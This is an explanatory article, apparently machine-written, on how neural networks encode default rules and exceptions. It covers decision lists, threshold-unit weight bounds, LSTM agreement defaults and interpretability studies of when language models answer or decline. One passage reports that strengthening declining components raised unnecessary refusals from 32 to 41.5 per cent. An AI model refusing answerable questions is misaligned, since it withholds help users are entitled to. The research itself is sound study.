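# Default Rules, Exceptions and Staged Decisions in Neural Networks, and How to Recover Them from Weights

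## What a default hierarchy is

A default hierarchy is a set of if-then rules in which a general rule gives the answer unless a more specific rule overrides it. The usual example has two rules: if an animal is a bird, it flies; if it is a penguin, it does not. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that training adjusts using examples. It can learn to work similarly, giving one answer to most inputs and another when it detects a special case. No programmer writes these rules, so researchers have to recover them from the trained network. They have worked on this since the 1990s, at first with networks of a few dozen units and more recently with language models. Exceptions are the hardest to recover because they are rare, so a set of rules that misses all of them can still agree with the network on almost every input.

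### Defaults, exceptions and censoring

Default hierarchies are central to *Induction*, a 1986 book by John Holland, Keith Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Paul Thagard. The book describes knowledge as a large collection of condition-action rules, many of which can match the same situation and conflict. According to Shalizi's review of the book, *The Best-Laid Schemes o' Mice an' Men*, when rules conflict, those with stricter conditions take precedence over those with looser ones, and those with a good record, summarized by a number called strength, tend to take precedence over those with a poor one.

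In the bird example, "if it is a bird, it flies" is the default rule and "if it is a penguin, it does not fly" is the exception. Both rules match a penguin, but the exception overrides the default because its condition is narrower. The default still applies to every other bird. Exceptions can also have exceptions. *Toward Defeasible Machine Learning*, by Madzime and Meyer, uses a chain of three rules: feature *a* predicts 1; *a* and *b* together predict 0; *a*, *b* and *c* together predict 1. An input with *a* and *c* but not *b* gets a 1 from the default, because *c* changes the prediction only when *b* is also present.

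A default hierarchy is compact because each new exception takes only one short extra rule. A single rule that held without exception would have to read "if it is a bird, and not a penguin, and not an ostrich, and not a kiwi, then it flies", and we would have to rewrite it each time another flightless bird turned up.

Learning such a hierarchy is harder than stating it, because a default that sometimes fails looks like a bad rule. Holyoak, Koh and Nisbett (1989), in *A Theory of Conditioning*, proposed a solution in a model of how rats learn to fear a signal. Take a rat that has learned "if a tone sounds, expect a shock". In the model, a rule that controls the animal's behaviour pays a fixed fraction *k* of its strength *s* and collects a reward *R* if its prediction comes true. When one rule acts alone, its strength changes by

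Δs = R − k·s

so a reliable rule settles at a strength of R/k, and a rule that fails, with a reward of zero, loses k·s. Now let the tone sometimes come with a light, and let no shock follow when it does. The tone rule would lose strength on every such trial, although it remains correct whenever the tone comes alone. The model therefore adds the rule "if light and tone, expect no shock" and tags it as an exception to the tone rule. When the exception matches, it can censor the default, which means that it takes the default's place on that occasion. The default has not acted, so it loses nothing.

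Censoring also lets a weaker rule displace a stronger one. In the model, correctly predicting safety earns a smaller reward than correctly predicting a shock, so the exception never becomes as strong as the default and would usually lose if the rules competed on strength alone.

A 1968 experiment by the psychologist Leon Kamin fits this account well. Rats learned over 16 trials that a noise came before a shock. One group then heard the noise without the shock for 12 trials, and its fear faded slowly. The other group had eight trials of noise and light together, also without shock, and its fear dropped almost at once. When the second group then heard the noise alone, much of the fear came back on the first trial, as expected if the old rule had survived underneath the exception. The simulation by Holyoak and colleagues reproduced the pattern, though the returning fear seemed to fade faster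 in the rats than in the model. They also acknowledged that their theory has trouble with some experiments in which extinguishing the fear of one cue changed the response to another cue that was absent from those trials, because in the theory only the rules that act gain or lose strength.

Default hierarchies attracted much interest in early research on learning classifier systems, which are programs that learn populations of such rules. According to *XCS-DH*, a conference paper on an attempt to revive them in these systems, researchers gave them up because of the credit assignment problem. When several rules jointly produce an answer, it is hard to work out which one should get the reward.

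### Ordered lists and unordered sets

Specificity is one way to decide which rule wins. Another is to put the rules in order. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, defined a decision list as a sequence of pairs

(f₁, v₁), (f₂, v₂), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ)

where each f is a test on the input, each v is an answer, and the last test is always true. The list's answer to an input x is the v that belongs to the first test x passes. One of his examples, on five yes-or-no inputs, runs: if x₁ is true and x₃ false, answer 0; otherwise, if x₁ is false and x₂ and x₅ are true, answer 1; otherwise, if x₃ and x₄ are both false, answer 1; otherwise answer 0. An input with only x₅ true fails the first two tests, passes the third and gets a 1.

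Rivest pointed out that such a list amounts to a general pattern with its exceptions placed first. The bird example becomes "penguin, no; bird, yes; anything else, no." If the first two items were swapped, the penguin test would never have any effect, because every penguin would already have passed the bird test. When each test may combine at most k conditions, decision lists can express everything that decision trees of depth k can, and more.

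An unordered rule set has no such sequence. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) describes how such a set produces an answer. If all the matching rules agree, the set gives their shared answer. If no rule matches, a fallback rule applies. If matching rules disagree, which the paper calls negative overlap, the set needs a tie-breaking strategy that the rules themselves do not supply. The textbook chapter *Decision Rules* mentions majority voting, possibly with more accurate rules counting for more. Two rules with different answers can conflict if some possible input satisfies both conditions. For example, a rule that requires a weight above 80 can conflict with one that requires a weight below 85, but a rule that requires a weight above 90 cannot. Siala and colleagues found that well-known rule-learning toolkits do not reliably avoid such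 conflicts or redundant conditions.

A decision list resolves every conflict between rules by their order, but the result may be arbitrary. Madzime and Meyer imagine a medical classifier with two rules, "fever predicts infection" and "rash predicts allergy", and a patient with both symptoms. In a decision list, whichever rule comes first wins. In a default hierarchy, neither rule overrides the other, because neither condition is a narrower version of the other. If the second rule were "fever and rash predict allergy", it would be a true exception to the first, and the conflict would disappear. Madzime and Meyer require that whenever two rules can match the same input and disagree, one rule's condition must be a narrower version of the other's. A set of rules that meets this requirement converts easily into a decision list, with the most specific rules first, but the reverse does not hold.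 Madzime, in *Toward a Defeasible Semantics for Symbolic Classifiers*, notes that RIPPER, a widely used program for learning rule lists, produces an order of priority but no nested chains of exceptions. An early rule in an ordered list is therefore not necessarily an exception to the later ones.

In a default hierarchy, a default can have a condition of its own, such as being a bird, and it matches the exceptional cases too. Rule learning often uses the word only for the last item of a list, which has no condition. That item is the limiting case, a default that matches everything.

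### Staged tests and postponed decisions

Each item in a decision list tests the raw input and then either answers or passes the case to the next item. Many procedures also keep intermediate results. In a staged test, one step computes a result and a later step uses it. For example, a nurse records a patient's temperature on arrival, and an hour later a doctor reads it from the chart to choose a drug. A postponed decision is a case that one step leaves for a later step to decide, as when a clerk approves the clearly acceptable applications, rejects the hopeless ones and leaves the rest for a committee.

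Storing a result and postponing a decision can each occur without the other. The nurse records a temperature for every patient, including those whose treatment was never in doubt, and the clerk may put an application in the tray without writing anything on it. An ordinary decision list postpones every case that fails its current test, but the only result it stores for later use is that the earlier tests failed.

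Rule systems test conditions in stages by chaining rules. Holyoak and colleagues sketched an extension of their model in which one rule, "if A then B", produces the intermediate result B on one cycle, which lets a second rule, "if B then C", match on the next. Training such a chain raises the credit assignment problem again, since only the last rule receives a reward directly. They adopted Holland's remedy, the bucket brigade, in which each rule passes part of its strength back to the rule that enabled it.

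### The parts of a network

A neural network contains no rules in this form. It takes an input, a row of numbers x₁ to xₙ that describe a case, with 1 and 0 standing for yes and no where the features are of that kind. Its basic element is the unit, which computes a single number from its inputs:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w₁ to wₙ correspond to the inputs, one for each. A positive weight raises the sum when its input is present, and a negative weight lowers it. The constant b is the bias, which is the sum when every input is zero. The activation function φ turns the sum into the unit's activation, a. A common choice is the rectifier, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Another is the sigmoid, which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1.

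Suppose a unit has a rectifier, a bias of −1 and two inputs, fever and rash, each with a weight of 1. With either symptom alone, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, so the activation is 0. With both, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the activation is 1. The unit therefore responds only to the combination. The numbers in a trained network are rarely this simple, and a unit may respond to dozens of combinations in different degrees.

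Units come in layers. In the simplest design, every unit in a layer receives the same inputs, and the layer's activations become the next layer's inputs. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. The final layer produces scores, usually one for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. Without the activation function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

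Training sets the weights and biases. It starts from random values, runs the network on examples with known answers, and measures the error with a formula called the loss. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = old w − η · (∂loss/∂w)

where η is a small step size. The procedure repeats this many thousands of times or more. At no point does it write down a rule or mark one case as an exception to another. If a default hierarchy appears, it does so because weights of that kind lowered the loss.

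### Three claims about a network and a rule list

Suppose a trained network answers "flies" for birds in general and "does not fly" for penguins. The claim that it "uses" the list *penguin, no; bird, yes; anything else, no* could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the network behaves as if it followed the list. Checking this only requires running the network and the list on the same inputs and measuring how often they agree, a share known as fidelity. High fidelity can be misleading when exceptions are rare. If one bird in a thousand is a penguin, the single rule "birds fly" agrees with the network on 99.9 per cent of birds but gets every penguin wrong.

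A stronger claim is that the list describes the network compactly. A matching list always exists, because n yes-or-no inputs give 2ⁿ possible cases and a list can have one item for each. Rivest made the same point about data. Turning every example into its own item is easy, but the resulting list is as long as the data and may predict new cases poorly. A short list that matches shows that the network's behaviour has a simple pattern. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that there is no such pattern, because finding the shortest list that fits a sample is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

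The strongest claim is that one part of the network computes "bird", another computes "penguin", and the effect of "penguin" cancels the effect of "bird". A match between the network's behaviour and a list of rules cannot establish this, even if the match is complete and the list is short. A program with the single rule "if it is a bird and not a penguin, it flies" gives the same answers, and so does a table of species, but neither contains a default that an exception overrides.

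Research on conditioning ran into the same difficulty. The leading theory before 1989, by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, had no exception rules. It added up a number for each cue, much as a unit does, so a tone worth +1 and a light worth −1 came to zero, and the rat showed no fear of the pair. An explicit exception rule predicts the same result. The two accounts make different predictions when the light appears alone and no shock follows. On the additive theory, the light's −1 is now an error, so training should move it towards zero and the light should lose its calming effect. On the rule account, the trial confirms that light means no shock, so the effect should last. Cynthia Zimmer-Hart and Rescorla ran the experiment in 1974, and the calming effect did not fade. Rats given the extra trials showed slightly more of it early on, though the difference was only marginally significant. This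 is evidence against simple addition, but it does not prove that rats have rules.

By the end of that training, rats with and without the extra trials behaved alike. In the model of Holyoak and colleagues, though, the extra trials strengthen the broad rule "light means no shock" at the expense of the narrower rule about light and tone together. This should affect the rats' behavior if the light later accompanies another feared signal, since only the broad rule would apply to the new combination.

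An experimenter can go further with a network than with a rat, by changing a suspected part directly and checking whether the answers for penguins change while those for other birds stay the same. Even so, behavioural tests cannot detect some structure. Madzime describes a default, "*a* predicts 1", with two exceptions that both predict 0, one for *a* with *b* and the other for *a* without *b*. The exceptions cover every case of *a*, so the default never determines the answer, and deleting it does not change observable behaviour. If a network contained such a default, an experimenter could find it only by examining the network's weights and activations.

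## How weights encode a default and its exceptions

A single unit can hold a complete default hierarchy. Suppose an office door follows this decision list: if the alarm is on, deny entry; otherwise, if the person is escorted, allow it; otherwise, if the person is a visitor, deny it; otherwise, allow it. A unit with three yes-or-no inputs can do the same job by computing

score = 1 − 2·visitor + 4·escorted − 8·alarm

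and opening the door when the score is positive. It gives the right answer in all eight possible cases:

| Features present | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | allow |
| visitor | −1 | deny |
| escorted | 5 | allow |
| visitor, escorted | 3 | allow |
| alarm | −7 | deny |
| alarm, visitor | −9 | deny |
| alarm, escorted | −3 | deny |
| alarm, visitor, escorted | −5 | deny |

An employee on an ordinary day has none of the three features, so the score is just the bias, 1, which is the default. Being a visitor lowers the score to −1, adding an escort raises it to 3, and adding an alarm lowers it to −5. The sign of each weight is the answer its test gives, and the size is the test's priority, because each weight can reverse the sign of whatever the lower-priority terms add up to. Changing the bias from 1 to −1 changes only one of the eight answers, the one for a person with no features,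 because in every other case the highest-priority test that succeeds determines the answer.

A guard following the list checks the alarm first and stops there if it is on. The unit adds all its terms together, so the visitor term lowers the score even when the alarm makes it irrelevant. With the alarm on, the score is −7 for an employee and −9 for a visitor. The door stays shut either way, but if another unit took this score as an input, the overridden test could still affect the result. The default also remains in the sum and is outweighed, whereas in the conditioning model of Holyoak and colleagues, an exception replaces the default. The unit can give one test priority over another, but it doesn't apply them in sequence. A network does that only when one layer works on the results of another.

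Reading the default from the bias also requires that zero stand for the ordinary state of each feature. Suppose the list gets a new first test, "if the person has no badge, deny". The matching term is −16·(1 − badge), which equals −16 + 16·badge, so the bias falls to −15 although the default, the last item of the list, is still "allow".

### How large the weights must grow

The door example is one case of a general result. Any decision list whose tests each look at a single yes-or-no feature can be written as one threshold unit, a unit whose output depends on whether its weighted sum passes a fixed value. Anthony (2004) notes this in *Generalization Error Bounds for Threshold Decision Lists* and credits it to a 1989 paper by Ehrenfeucht and colleagues.

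The proof uses a construction from Klivans and Servedio's *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*. In its simplest form, the default is a bias of 1 or −1. The last test has a weight of size 2, the one before it 4, the one before that 8, and so on, each with the sign of its answer. Suppose the first test that succeeds on an input has a weight of size 2ʲ. The earlier tests have failed and add nothing. The later tests and the bias can add up to at most 2ʲ⁻¹ + … + 2 + 1 = 2ʲ − 1, which is too little to reverse the sign. For three tests, this construction produces exactly the door unit.

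The weights in a list often don't need to double. The door also works with the score 1 − 2·visitor + 2·escorted − 4·alarm, because a weight only has to outweigh the lower-priority terms with the opposite sign. If a list has a hundred exceptions and they all deny, a weight of −2 for each is enough, however many apply at once. The weights grow when the answers alternate because exceptions have exceptions of their own.

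The standard worst case is a function called odd-max-bit. It takes a row of *n* yes-or-no inputs, finds the last yes, and answers according to whether its position is odd or even. The door rule is odd-max-bit with three inputs, where visitor is in position 1, escorted in position 2 and alarm in position 3. Odd positions deny and even positions allow.

If the weights are whole numbers and no score may be zero, the weights must grow quickly as tests are added. The smallest possible sizes for the first three tests are 2, 2 and 4. A fourth test that allows entry must keep the score positive even when visitor and alarm are both on, so 1 − 2 − 4 + w must be at least 1, which makes w at least 6. The next weights are at least 10, 16 and 26, each the sum of the two before it. The largest weight is at least 13,530 with 20 alternating tests and about 25 billion with 50. Using fractions does not avoid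 the problem, because the ratio between the largest weight and the score in the closest case still grows. A long chain of exceptions to exceptions is therefore unlikely to be encoded in one unit of a real network, where inputs are noisy and numbers have limited precision.

Klivans and Servedio state that, in general, a single threshold unit for odd-max-bit needs total weight 2^Ω(n), which is exponential in the number of inputs, and that 2^O(n) is enough. They also describe a theorem that Richard Beigel proved in 1994, which shows that the unit still needs weight 2^Ω(n/d²) if each term can combine up to *d* of the original inputs. This exponent is smaller, but for a fixed *d* it still grows linearly with n.

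*Attribute-Efficient Learning and Weight-Degree Tradeoffs for Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Servedio, Tan and Thaler, 2012) outlines Beigel's argument, which divides the inputs into blocks of about d² each and goes through them in turn. At each stage, changing only the inputs in the current block can at least double the size of the score. Otherwise, there would be a polynomial of degree *d* that stays within narrow limits yet rises very steeply at some point, which Markov's inequality for polynomials rules out. The score can therefore be doubled about n/d² times, and the total weight must be at least as large as the final score.

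Klivans and Servedio showed that Beigel's bound is nearly exact when *d* is no larger than about the cube root of *n*, and *Polynomial Threshold Functions for Decision Lists* (2022) removed the remaining gap in a slightly smaller range. For larger *d*, Servedio and colleagues proved a stronger lower bound of 2^Ω(√(n/d)).

Large weights allow shorter conditions, but they are unnecessary if every condition excludes all of its exceptions. For example, the door could use the terms "alarm", "escorted and no alarm" and "visitor, not escorted and no alarm", plus a fourth that is true when none of these is. Exactly one of the four terms is true in any case, so each can have a weight of 1 or −1.

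They also make learning harder, at least for Winnow, a well-studied algorithm that multiplies its weights up or down after each mistake. The known limit on its number of mistakes grows with the square of the total weight. For a list of *k* tests on *n* features, the limit is 2^O(k)·log n. Klivans and Servedio cut the exponent to roughly the cube root of *k* by running Winnow on combinations of features, but this takes much more computing time per example.

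### Exceptions that need a hidden unit

An exception can depend on two features together. Suppose the door should admit everyone except visitors at night. One unit can still implement this rule with the score 3 − 2·visitor − 2·night, which is negative only when both features are present. Read separately, the weights suggest only that being a visitor and arriving at night each count slightly against entry. A reader has to add them to the bias to find the actual rule.

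With two such exceptions a single unit can fail altogether. Let the door deny visitors at night, and also deny anyone carrying equipment on an expired permit, and allow everyone else. Now compare four people:

- a visitor at night, whom the door should deny;
- someone carrying equipment on an expired permit, whom it should also deny;
- a visitor carrying equipment, whom it should allow;
- someone at night with an expired permit and no equipment, whom it should allow.

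The scores of the first two people add up to twice the bias plus all four weights, and so do the scores of the last two. But the first total has to be zero or less and the second has to be positive, so no choice of weights works.

Two hidden units solve the problem. One computes φ(visitor + night − 1) and the other φ(equipment + expired − 1), where φ is the rectifier. Like the fever-and-rash unit, each outputs zero unless both of its features are present. The output unit computes 1 − 2h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden units' activations. The default is again the output unit's bias, and each exception is now a single feature with its own weight.

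The same design works for a list of any length. If every test in a decision list is a threshold unit, the whole list is a threshold unit on top of threshold units. Anthony points out that this is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. To show how exceptions reduce the number of tests, he gives the example of a list that detects whether an odd number of ten inputs are on. The list outputs "no" if all ten are on; otherwise "yes" if at least nine are on; otherwise "no" if at least eight are on; and so on down to one. Each condition is a narrower version of the next, so this is a default hierarchy ten levels deep. Without overriding, using only conditions for "yes" joined by "or", the same function takes 512 threshold tests.

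Even with a hidden layer, a network needs unequal weights to encode priority without using a very large number of units. *Lower Bounds for Linear Decision Lists* (2019) considers a version of odd-max-bit where each position holds a combination of features rather than a single feature. A network computes this easily if it has one hidden unit per combination and output weights that double from one position to the next. If every unit in both layers can only take a plain majority vote, the number of units has to grow faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs.

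An exception can also switch off the hidden unit that carries a default, instead of outweighing the default. For example, a rectifier unit with a bias of 1 and a weight of −2 from some feature has an activation of 1 when the feature is absent. When the feature is present, the unit's input is −1 and its activation is 0, so the default doesn't reach the next layer. This is closer to the censoring in Holyoak and colleagues' model, and something like it appears in the language models described below.

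### Singular and masculine as defaults

All these units are hand-built. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) describes an early case of defaults in a trained language model, an LSTM. An LSTM is a network that reads a sentence one word at a time. At each word, it updates its memory by multiplying the old memory by one set of numbers, called the forget gate, and adding new content multiplied by another set, called the input gate. Each gate has its own biases, and so does the new content. The model had two layers of 650 units each, and other researchers had trained it on Wikipedia text to predict the next word.

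The first test was number agreement. In "The boys near the car greet", the verb must agree with "boys", not the nearer noun "car". The model passed if it scored "greet" higher than "greets". It usually did, but the higher score could have come from the subject, from other words or from the biases.

To separate these sources, Jumelet and colleagues extended contextual decomposition. This method runs the network as usual but splits every internal number into two parts, one from a chosen phrase and one from everything else. Activation functions do not split into a sum, so the method averages each input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could have been added. Multiplying a gate by the memory also mixes the parts, producing 15 cross-terms at each word. The extension lets the researcher choose which of those terms count as part of the phrase, and so keep or remove the influence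 of the biases.

The results below show the percentage of sentences in which the correct verb form scored higher. The "biases only" column leaves out the content of the words, except for any effect the words have on how much the gates let through.

| Subject, then nearer noun | Whole model | Subject only | Biases only | Subject without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
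| singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

With the biases alone, the model chose a singular verb almost every time. With the subject alone and no biases, it got nearly all the plurals right but did much worse on singulars. We would expect this if singular were the default and a plural subject the exception. Singular nouns carry some information, since 72.7 and 60.5 per cent are better than guessing, but most of the preference for a singular verb does not come from them.

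The second test used pronouns, in sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she". The model preferred "he" in every sentence when both people were male, and in 1.2 per cent of sentences when both were female. With the biases alone, it preferred "he" in every sentence, whatever the people's genders. Part of this default is in the output layer, where "he" has a bias of 7.75 and "she" has a bias of 6.09. Language models exponentiate scores to get probabilities, so this difference of 1.66 makes "he" about five times as likely as "she" if nothing else distinguishes them.

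Weak evidence did not override the masculine default. Jumelet and colleagues replaced the kings and brides with stereotypically male or female job titles, such as doctor and nurse. Even when both titles were stereotypically female, the model preferred "he" in 84.6 per cent of sentences.

The default is not always the more common answer, even though training usually picks that answer up first. For pronouns, the default was "he", which was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in the training text. For verbs, the default was singular, although the plural forms used in the test were more than five times as frequent as the singular ones. The output layer's biases favoured the plural forms on average, but the biases of the gates, deeper in the network, favoured the singular and outweighed them. Reading the default from the output biases alone would therefore have given the wrong answer. Part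 of the explanation for the singular default may be that English plural verbs look like infinitives, so many occurrences of "greet" in the training text were not plural verbs.

The exact percentages depend on how the method divides the credit. An earlier version of the analysis always put the biases first when averaging over orders, which gives them a larger share. Without the biases, accuracy on simple singular sentences was 7.7 per cent in that version and 69.7 per cent in the final one. Both versions point to the same default. Jumelet and colleagues found similar results in a second LSTM, but said that a wider range of models would be needed to learn how defaults relate to frequency.

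Transformers, which process the words of a text in parallel, have since replaced LSTMs. Researchers traced how one transformer, Google's Gemma 2 2B, continues "The keys on the cabinet" and found an internal signal that seems to fire at the end of plural subjects. This fits the idea that the model uses a plural verb only when it detects evidence for one, but it does not show that the model defaults to the singular otherwise.

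### Declining to answer as a default

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a different kind of default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from 2024. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. The model replied that it was sorry but could not find a record of him. Without the chat format, it had continued a sentence about his sport with "pickleball". A model that has only learned to continue text tends to guess, but further training as an assistant had taught this one to decline.

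To find out how, the researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, patterns of activity that each respond to something recognisable, such as a famous person or a kind of question. They then graphed which features raised or lowered which others on a given prompt. A group of "can't answer" features pushed the model towards its apology, and these received direct positive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. So the model tends to decline before the content of the question has any effect. Features for unfamiliar names pushed the same way, and they too seemed to be on by default, because a generic feature for first names activated them.

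The exception appeared when the researchers asked about Michael Jordan. Features related to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" group, and the model output "basketball". Written like the door rule, the list is "if the name is familiar, answer; otherwise, decline."

The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they turned up the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model stopped declining and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. Both results fit the proposed default and exception. However, turning on the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, which does not fit the proposal. The changes also had to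 be large compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests the graph captures only part of the mechanism. The published examples were ones where the method had worked well.

The same mechanism can produce wrong answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly, and turning them down far enough made the model decline to answer. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined without any intervention. The exception's condition seems too broad, because it responds to a familiar name even when the model cannot recall the particular fact.

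*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found the same kind of signal in other models. It identified internal directions, patterns of activity that a researcher can add or subtract, which distinguish known from unknown entities. Adding them could make a chat model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. The tool that found these directions was trained on the base model, before any chat training, yet the directions still affected the chat model's refusals, so chat training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response. The directions also disrupted a later step that normally carries facts about the entity to the end of the prompt, so they may affect what the model can retrieve as well as whether it declines.

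Researchers disagree about how much information such signals contain. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know*, argue that internal states reflect patterns of knowledge recall rather than whether the answer is true. That would explain the Karpathy error, since a well-known name triggers plenty of recall. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found more useful information in a Llama model. With refusals excluded, a classifier that read the model's internal state could tell right answers from wrong ones on PopQA, a set of factual questions, about 21 percentage points better than the text of the question allowed. The two findings are compatible if strong recall usually, but not always, goes with a correct answer.

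### Do other models have the same default?

Several groups have rebuilt Anthropic's method for open models, whose weights anyone can download. They have reproduced many of the original findings, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a small experiment on Gemma 2 2B, repeated the Batkin test by adding features for Michael Jordan at twice their normal strength. This raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent and made it the top answer. The result is weaker evidence for an override than Anthropic's, because Jordan's features carry information about basketball as well as familiarity.

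A closer parallel comes from experiments in which researchers add an artificial pattern for some concept to a model's activity and ask the model whether it detects anything unusual. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which studied a Gemma model, "gate" features linked to the answer "no" were active when there was nothing to detect, and adding a concept suppressed them. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes the same arrangement as two stages, in which early "evidence carrier" features suppress later gates that produce a default negative answer. Its own experiments, on different components of the network, found a small circuit with a gate in three families of models. The rule "no, unless something is detected" differs from "decline, unless the name is familiar", but in both cases evidence suppresses a default response.

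The strongest evidence for the opposite default comes from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They gave ten open models from five families both answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before the first word of each reply, they compared the model's highest score for a word that begins an answer with its highest score for a word that begins something like "I don't know". The difference between the two scores predicted whether the model would answer in 97.6 per cent of cases. Like the door's score, this difference is a constant plus positive and negative contributions, which here come from the network's components.

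Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the most important components by putting an adjustable dial on each one and training the dials twice, once under pressure to keep every component and once under pressure to remove every component. The components that resisted the pressure made up a median of 5.2 per cent of the network. Those that pushed towards answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that pushed towards declining came later and were often too weak to reverse the result. On average, 27 per cent of unanswerable questions still had a score that favoured answering, ranging from 11 per cent in the best model to 41 per cent in the worst. In terms of the door example, these models have a bias towards "allow" and an exception whose weight is often too small.

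Strengthening the declining components up to threefold reduced wrong attempts to answer from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent but raised unnecessary refusals from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. Some wrong attempts remained even when these components were strengthened a thousandfold. Unexpectedly, removing the components that promote answering flipped 31.7 per cent of cases from declining to answering and only 3.4 per cent the other way. Those components evidently also help to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rather than only adding a fixed push towards answering.

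The two accounts are less contradictory than they look. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer or with missing information, whereas the Anthropic researchers mostly asked about people. The rules "decline unless the answer is known" and "answer unless it is unknown" also produce the same behaviour when exactly one of the two signals, known or unknown, is present. They produce different behaviour when neither signal is present, or when both are. To find a model's default, an experimenter would have to suppress both signals at once and see whether the model answers or declines.

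The default probably differs between models. On PopQA, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that the Llama model refused 62.9 per cent of the time and a Qwen model 1.7 per cent. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested a panel of models on people of varying obscurity and found a similar split. Some models mostly said they did not know the obscure people, while others never refused and always produced a confident biography. Refusal rates cannot identify the mechanism, but there is little reason to look for a default of refusing in a model that never refuses.

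Declining can also be an exception. A model that can answer a question about a dangerous chemical may still refuse because the request is harmful. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of closely matched prompts. It found that they share an internal commitment to refuse, and that the reason for refusing becomes distinct only in the final layers. For a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, this suggests a list with the same alternating shape as the door rule: if the request is harmful, decline; otherwise, if the answer is known, give it; otherwise, decline. If so, either the highest-priority exception or the default could produce a refusal, and the two refusals could look alike.

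## How networks stage tests and postpone decisions

A single unit can rank its tests by the size of their weights, but applying them in sequence takes more than one layer. An early layer computes the first test and passes the result forward in its activations, and a later layer combines that result with other information.

Adding numbers on paper works this way. Let *s* be the sum of the two digits in a column. If *s* is 10 or more, we carry a 1 to the next column on the left. Two rectifier units can compute the carry:

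carry = φ(s − 9) − φ(s − 10)

For whole numbers, the formula gives 0 when *s* is 9 or less and 1 when *s* is 10 or more. With *s* = 15, for example, it gives 6 − 5 = 1. A later layer can add the carry to the next column's sum and apply the same formula to the total. Until then, the network has to keep that column's sum available.

A transformer can stage a test across its layers, across positions in the text, or both. It splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single digits. At each token's position it keeps a long row of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to that row. What one layer writes there stays available to later layers unless one of them overwrites it. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and a small ordinary network called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Recurrent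 networks, which read their input one item at a time, can also stage a test by holding a number until a later one arrives.

### Carrying as a postponed decision

A decision list can determine whether a column carries when adding two numbers. If the column's digits sum to 10 or more, it carries. If they sum to 8 or less, it doesn't, because a carry from the right brings the sum to 9 at most. Otherwise the digits sum to 9, and the column does the same as the column to its right. This last rule postpones the decision. In the units column, which has nothing to its right, a 9 does not carry.

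Take 457 + 548, reading from the left:

- The hundreds are 4 + 5 = 9, so the decision waits for the tens.
- The tens are 5 + 4 = 9, so the decision waits for the units.
- The units are 7 + 8 = 15, so they carry.

In 457 + 548, the tens and hundreds digits each sum to 9, so whether those columns carry depends on the units. The units sum to 15 and carry a 1, which brings the tens to 10. The tens then carry a 1 into the hundreds, which also reach 10, so the answer is 1005. If the second number were 542, the units would sum to 9 and nothing would carry, so changing that one digit would change every digit of the answer, to 999.

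People avoid the problem by adding from the right. A language model normally writes the answer from the left, so it has to resolve the whole chain before it writes anything. But long chains are rare. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to 8 or less, 45 to 10 or more, and only 10 to exactly 9. With random digits, two particular columns both sum to 9 in one question out of 100, and five particular columns all do in one out of 100,000. A network can therefore handle chains badly and still get most sums right.

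### Small transformers trained on addition

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. In their account, the network computes a digit in the middle of the answer from three columns. One head adds the two digits in the answer digit's column, ignoring carries. Another reads the next column to the right and distinguishes three cases: a carry, a sum of exactly 9, or neither. The last head reads the column after that and distinguishes only a carry from no carry. The MLP turns the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations into a digit.

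To check what the heads do, Quirke and Barez ablated each one by replacing its output with its average. On questions without carries, ablating the head that adds the digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. They did not test the MLP's table of 60 combinations directly.

The network also postpones its computation. Ablations showed that it uses nothing computed before the equals sign, although it could start comparing digits while the second number is still coming in. It then works out each digit only one step before writing it.

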